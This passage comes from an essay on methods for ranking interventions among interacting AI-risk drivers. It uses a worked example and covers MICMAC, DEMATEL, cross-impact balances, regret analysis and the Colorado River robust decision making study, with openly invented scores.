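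Row sums leave out indirect effects. Racing acts directly only on evaluation, but through evaluation it also affects misuse and lockdown. Michel Godet and a colleague proposed MICMAC in 1974, during a study of nuclear energy in France, to include such paths. Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, explain that a group scores each direct influence from 0 to 3 and a computer then multiplies the matrix by itself several times. Each multiplication makes the paths one arrow longer. A driver's influence over paths of *p* arrows is

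*rᵢ*(*p*) = Σⱼ (*Aᵖ*)ᵢⱼ,

where *A* is the matrix of scores without their signs. The path from racing through evaluation to misuse, for example, adds 2 × 2 = 4 to racing's influence over two arrows. The ranking usually settles by the time the paths are four or five arrows long.

DEMATEL, which also dates from the 1970s, adds up paths of every length but gives less weight to long ones. The analyst divides every score by the largest row sum and then calculates

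*T* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

where *A* is now the matrix of divided scores and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row sum of *T* is a driver's total influence, and each column sum is its dependence on the others.

These are the results for the running example without the backlash:

| Measure | Racing | Evaluation | Misuse | Lockdown |
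|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MICMAC, paths of two arrows | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| MICMAC, paths of five arrows | 84 | 114 | 153 | 135 |
| The same, with every arrow scored 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| DEMATEL, total influence | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| DEMATEL, influence minus dependence | +1.5 | 0 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

Misuse ranks first on most measures, but lockdown ranks first if every arrow counts equally, and racing ranks first if the analyst subtracts dependence. Analysts often don't explain their choice of measure. *Where have all the equations gone?* (Settanni, Heijungs and Srai, 2022) points out that it isn't always clear whether a MICMAC study multiplied the scores or only ones and zeros.

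They also found that MICMAC's users assume, without proof, that the ranking will settle as longer paths are counted. If the arrows form no loops, there are no long paths to count. If lockdown affected nothing, for instance, the example would become a chain from racing to evaluation to misuse to lockdown. Misuse would rank first on paths of one arrow, evaluation on paths of two and racing on paths of three. On paths of four, every driver would score zero. *Stability of cross impact matrices* likewise finds that a stable ranking doesn't always exist, and that counting indirect paths can change the ranking a lot.

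DEMATEL divides every score by the largest row sum, which normally makes the series converge but also makes totals hard to compare between matrices. Adding the backlash cuts racing's total influence from 5.0 to 0.9, even though racing's own score is unchanged, because DEMATEL now divides every score by 5 instead of 3.

The most serious fault of these methods for choosing interventions is that they use non-negative scores. When the backlash is included, the loop from racing through evaluation and misuse back to racing is balancing, with a strength of 2 × 2 × −2 = −8. Without signs, the same loop counts as 8 points of influence.

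Arcade and colleagues also advise groups not to record two drivers as directly influencing each other, except as a last resort. A group that followed this advice might keep the arrow from misuse to lockdown and drop the one from lockdown to misuse. Its model would then lack the balancing loop that is the main argument for a lockdown.

Indirect paths can still change a group's mind in useful ways. In a study of an African country with 65 variables, the quality of state intervention rose from eighth place to second when MICMAC included indirect paths, and the quality of economic infrastructure fell from 15th to 31st. Arcade and colleagues estimate that about 80% of MICMAC results confirm what the group already thought. They regard this as a kind of validation, but it is weak because the same group supplied the scores. The surprising 20% are more useful because the group can trace the paths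 behind these results and decide whether it believes them.

Nilsson, Weitz and Carlsen used a more limited calculation to set Sweden's priorities among the United Nations' development goals. Their calculation included how progress on one target affects others and how those effects spread one step further. Paths this short are easier to check by hand than paths of five arrows.

Influence scores are also a reasonable way to choose which drivers to study more closely. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* proposes using an influence analysis to find the key drivers, then CIB to find which combinations of their states are consistent.

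### Forcing one driver into a state

A more direct way to test an intervention is to make the change in the model and see what follows. The research group behind CIB lists intervention analysis among the method's uses on ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page. In the version used here, the analyst fixes one driver in the desired state, ignores the pressure on it, and checks which states of the other three are consistent.

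The outcomes below list racing, evaluation, misuse and lockdown, in that order:

| Forced state | Row sum, without and with backlash | Outcome without backlash | Outcome with backlash at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low racing | 2, 2 | Low, thorough, rare, open | Low, thorough, rare, open |
| Thorough evaluation | 2, 2 | Low, thorough, rare, open | High, thorough, rare, open |
| Rare misuse | 3, 5 | Low, thorough, rare, open | High, thin, rare, open |
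| Tight lockdown | 3, 3 | High, thin, frequent, tight | No stable outcome |

With the backlash included, misuse has by far the highest row sum and racing has one of the lowest, yet suppressing misuse gives a worse outcome than capping racing. When misuse is rare, the backlash that was holding racing down disappears, so racing becomes high and evaluation becomes thin. The row sum correctly shows that misuse has strong effects, but not that one of them is useful and would be lost if misuse were suppressed.

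An absolute row sum also doesn't show the direction of a driver's influence. Without the backlash, forcing a tight lockdown gives the worst outcome in the table, while forcing an open regime gives low racing, thorough evaluation and rare misuse. This ranking depends on the disputed effect of a lockdown on racing pressure. If a lockdown reduces racing pressure, with a score of −1 instead of +1, a tight lockdown leads to low racing, thorough evaluation and rare misuse, while an open regime leads to high racing, thin evaluation and frequent misuse. Changing the sign reverses the ranking of the two policies but leaves every absolute row sum the same.

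The totals also show whether an intervention has to be permanent. Without the backlash, the good outcome sustains itself, so a government could cap racing for a while and then lift the cap. With the backlash, racing would face a net pressure of +1 to become high again. Evaluation kept thorough by a rule would face +1 towards thin testing, and suppressed misuse would face +3 towards frequent attacks, so attacks would soon return if the police stopped suppressing them.

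A forced state assumes that the intervention succeeds completely, but a real policy only pushes a driver in some direction. Suppose a policy can push any driver by two points. In the dangerous scenario without backlash, racing has a total of +1, so the push is enough to make it low. Evaluation has a total of +3, so the same push leaves the total at +1 and evaluation stays thin. Mandatory testing looks as good as a cap on racing if both succeed completely, but worse if both give only a moderate push.

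The scores are invented, so none of these results is evidence about which real policy is best. Even if experts filled in the matrix, the ranking would only reflect what they believe. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists this among the method's limitations, under the heading "CIB Does Not Study Reality but Mental Models of Reality".

### Many models instead of one

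If experts disagree about an arrow, an analyst can run every intervention under each view instead of choosing one. The running example has four arrows worth varying in this way:

- Lockdown adds to racing (+1) or reduces it (−1).
- Misuse reduces racing (−2), adds to it (+2) or has no effect.
- Lockdown makes testing thinner (+1) or more thorough (−1).
- Racing makes testing thinner (+2) or has no effect.

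These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 models. The table counts the models that have at least one consistent outcome and whose consistent outcomes all have the desired state.

| Forced state | Misuse is rare | Evaluation is thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Low racing | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Thorough evaluation | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 (forced) |
| Rare misuse | 24 of 24 (forced) | 12 of 24 |
| Tight lockdown | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

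Capping racing was the most reliable option in the first comparison, but that result depended on the arrow from racing to evaluation. Capping racing guarantees rare misuse in all 12 models that have this arrow, but not in the other 12. Forcing thorough evaluation guarantees it in all 24.

That perfect score also depends on the assumption, made in all 24 models, that thorough testing reduces misuse. If testing has no effect on misuse, forcing it gives no stable outcome. Someone inclined to favour mandatory testing should therefore first check whether it reduces misuse, for example by retesting old AI models to see whether longer tests would have caught the abilities that attackers later used.

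Like the basin sizes in CIB, these counts aren't probabilities, because some of the 24 models may be far more plausible than others.

### Published coefficients for AI risks

Published measurements could narrow the range of models, if they measured the right thing. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a matrix of interaction coefficients. Numbers like these are easy to copy into a model, but a coefficient means little without a definition. Suppose two risks each have a 20% chance, and a matrix gives their interaction as +0.5. If the first risk occurs, the chance of the second could be any of these:

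| Meaning of +0.5 | Chance of the second risk |
|---|---|
| The odds rise by half | 27% |
| The probability rises by half | 30% |
| The two events have a correlation of 0.5 | 60% |
| The probability rises by 50 percentage points | 70% |

It could also mean that the second risk does 50% more damage, with no change in its probability.

A reader then needs to know where the number came from. Several figures in the AI literature look like interaction coefficients but have very different origins:

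| Figure | What lies behind it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.994 (Kilian and colleagues) | Survey ratings of possible conditions | Whether people rate two conditions alike |
| Odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9 (Fernández Domingos and Han) | Paid participants playing a racing game | Response to a rival's last move |
| Multipliers of 0.8 to 23.2 (McCaslin and colleagues) | Eight superforecasters and 11 experts | How much an event would change a forecast |
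| Changes in cyberattack factors (Murray, Quarks and colleagues) | Nine experts for one kind of attack, a language model for eight | Estimated effect of AI on each factor |

The estimates by Murray and colleagues come closest to what a modeller needs, because the experts judged a causal effect and wrote down their reasons. But they estimated how much a more capable AI model helps attackers, which isn't one of the arrows in the running example. None of the four figures measures how strongly racing, evaluation, misuse and lockdown affect one another outside a game or a survey.

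Readers should treat a coefficient in the Longterm Wiki's matrix, or in any other, as its author's judgement unless the entry names the measurements or experts behind it. A modeller can still use it as a starting point, but should vary both its sign and its size, and just as widely when it is given to two decimal places.

Poor documentation is common in other fields too. Settanni and colleagues reviewed 50 applications of MICMAC, DEMATEL and a related method to supply-chain risk. Only half included any equations, and fewer than half explained how the experts' judgements were obtained. Only one referred correctly to the original MICMAC procedure. Anyone publishing an AI risk matrix could easily do better by giving, for each number, its definition, the question put to experts, their individual answers and the evidence they relied on.

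### Choosing between real options

Real options also differ in cost and feasibility, which influence scores leave out. A careful comparison could go like this:

1. Describe each option as something a particular organisation can do, such as "the regulator requires eight weeks of outside testing".
2. Drop the options that nobody has the power or the staff to carry out.
3. Estimate the cost and side effects of the rest, including harm to people who use AI legitimately.
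4. Build several plausible models by changing the disputed signs, strengths, delays and missing arrows.
5. Run every option in every model, along with doing nothing.
6. Prefer an option that does well in most of the models and isn't disastrous in the others.
7. Find the assumptions that reverse the ranking, and research those first.

A useful measure for the sixth step is regret, the difference between an option's result in a model and the best result any option achieves in that model. In the earlier simulation, an open regime with ordinary testing leads to 72 attacks over three years. The lockdown leads to 69 attacks if it doubles the number of weaknesses that testers miss, and to 44 if it has no effect on testing. A third option is to use longer tests that halve the number of missed weaknesses from the start, with no lockdown. By the same equations, this leads to 46 attacks.

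| Option | Attacks if lockdown weakens testing | Attacks if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| Lockdown | 69 | 44 | 23 |
| Longer tests | 46 | 46 | 2 |

The lockdown is the best option in one of the two models, but by only two attacks, and in the other it is 23 attacks worse than longer tests. A government that can't tell which model is right should choose longer tests, unless they cost much more or delay valuable products.

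The example also shows when research is worth paying for. Learning how a lockdown affects testing could reverse the ranking, but with these numbers it would prevent only two more attacks. If longer tests cut missed weaknesses by a tenth instead of half, choosing them would still leave about 67 attacks. The lockdown would then result in 23 fewer attacks than longer tests in one model and two more in the other, so the government should first find out how well longer tests work.

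### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Robust decision making applies this approach on a large scale. Analysts start with the options instead of a forecast. They run each option through thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then redesign it and test it again. They aim for an option with low regret across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

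The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states, with help from RAND, used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Nobody knew how far climate change would reduce the river's flow or how fast demand would grow. The team combined many possible sequences of streamflow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations. This gave 23,508 futures, and the team simulated the river month by month to 2060 in each.

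One main goal was to keep the surface of the Lake Mead reservoir above 1,000 feet. The team looked for conditions shared by the futures in which existing policies failed. The downstream states were vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million a year during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Water managers can watch for those conditions without agreeing on how likely they are.

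The team then tested four sets of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. The simulated managers added the next measure only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a trigger. In futures with declining supply, the two sets that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A set chosen for its environmental benefits cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The states went on to develop low-regret measures.

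The study didn't find a plan that worked in every future. Follow-up work by Evan Bloom in 2015 found that early triggers led to unnecessary spending in wet futures and late ones to shortages in dry futures. It also suggested that the measures would probably be insufficient if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the drought in the basin as unexpectedly severe and long, so the attention to dry futures was justified. But nobody can measure how much the method improved the states' decisions on the Colorado River, because there is no comparison case in which they planned in the ordinary way.

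The method would be harder to apply to AI. The Colorado team mainly varied the inputs to a model of rivers and reservoirs, where more inflow clearly raises the water level. With AI, analysts aren't even sure whether some factors raise or lower others, so they have to vary the model's structure as well as its inputs. They could easily leave out the correct structure, and testing 23,508 futures would not make up for that omission.

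Triggers may be the most useful part to borrow. In the simulated lockdown, attacks fall in the long run only if testers miss fewer than about 1.7 weaknesses per model. A government could impose the lockdown with a rule that outside testers regain access if retests find more missed weaknesses than that. The rule would limit the damage if the government had misjudged the testing, but only once the retests came in, and people outside the lockdown would have to carry them out.

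### When a simple ranking is enough

Modelling how risk drivers interact is sometimes not worth the effort. If a developer finds a flaw that lets users bypass an AI model's safeguards, and can fix it in a day with no effect on anything else, it should do so. A ranking of separate risks, such as the MIT survey's, is also enough for deciding which harms are serious, as when a hospital chooses which emergencies to rehearse.

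Interactions can also be too weak to change which option is best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option directly prevents ten attacks a year and another prevents four at the same cost. If side effects could raise or lower each figure by at most two, the first option would still prevent at least eight attacks and the second at most six, so the analyst can choose the first without modelling the side effects. If side effects could change each figure by up to five, the first might prevent only five attacks and the second as many as nine, so a model of the interactions would be worth building.

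A few people who disagree can estimate that limit in an afternoon, whereas Arcade and colleagues allow three to six months for a full structural analysis. But the limit has to cover the whole period that matters, because side effects can take months to appear, as they did in the simulated lockdown.
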